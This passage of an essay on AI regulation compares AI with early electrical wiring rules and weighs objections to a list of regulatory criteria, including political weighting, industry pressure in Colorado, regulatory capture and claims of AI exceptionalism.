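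The mechanism was clear, and inspectors could measure voltage and check insulation. Each death was irreversible, but the accidents were small and gave ample warning. Families could sue, although it could be hard to establish which company's wire had caused the death. The criteria therefore support specific rules on insulating and burying wires, but not Edison's ban or a single law for everything that used electricity.

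The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) compares AI with electric power and warns of "targeting errors", rules that prohibit useful activities while missing the harm. Edison's proposed ban on alternating current would have been one, because alternating current could carry power much farther than direct current, which could also start fires. But wiring needed its own rules even though electricity was a general-purpose technology, and insurers and engineers agreed on a national wiring code in 1897. Likewise, AI's breadth is a poor reason to reject a narrow rule about a particular danger.

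### Objections to any list

The most serious objection is that deciding how much weight to give each criterion is a political choice. Two people can agree on every entry for AI in the table and still disagree about how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. A list of criteria can't remove that choice, but it can show where people disagree. Someone who opposes testing models for hacking ability has to say whether they think the tests don't work, the danger is small, or the delay isn't worth it.

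Political pressure can also keep a rule from meeting the criterion about review. Colorado lawmakers dropped their requirement for impact assessments after complaints about the burden, opposition from industry and xAI's lawsuit. The requirement never took effect, so nobody learned whether it would have reduced discrimination. A review should at least consider evidence about the harm as well as complaints about the burden.

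Regulators can become too close to the companies they oversee. Measuring a danger requires technical knowledge, and most of the experts work for AI developers. Those companies may favor tests that they can pass and smaller rivals can't afford. Published tests, independent examiners and duties limited to the most capable models would reduce the problem, but a regulator can still easily depend on a company's account, as happened with the 737 MAX.

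Luccioni and LaCroix argue that people routinely use AI's supposed uniqueness to justify weakening ordinary legal duties, and that talk of catastrophe helps companies attract investment for "safer" systems. This is a good reason to judge each risk separately. Even if AI needs a special rule on biological weapons, for example, Workday would still have to comply with age discrimination law.

An analyst can influence the result of applying the criteria by choosing how broadly to describe a case. "AI in hiring" sounds new, while "standardized screening of applicants" sounds like something courts have handled for decades. No one can apply the criteria to an unforeseen harm, so governments also need general law and a way to notice the first instances of harm quickly.
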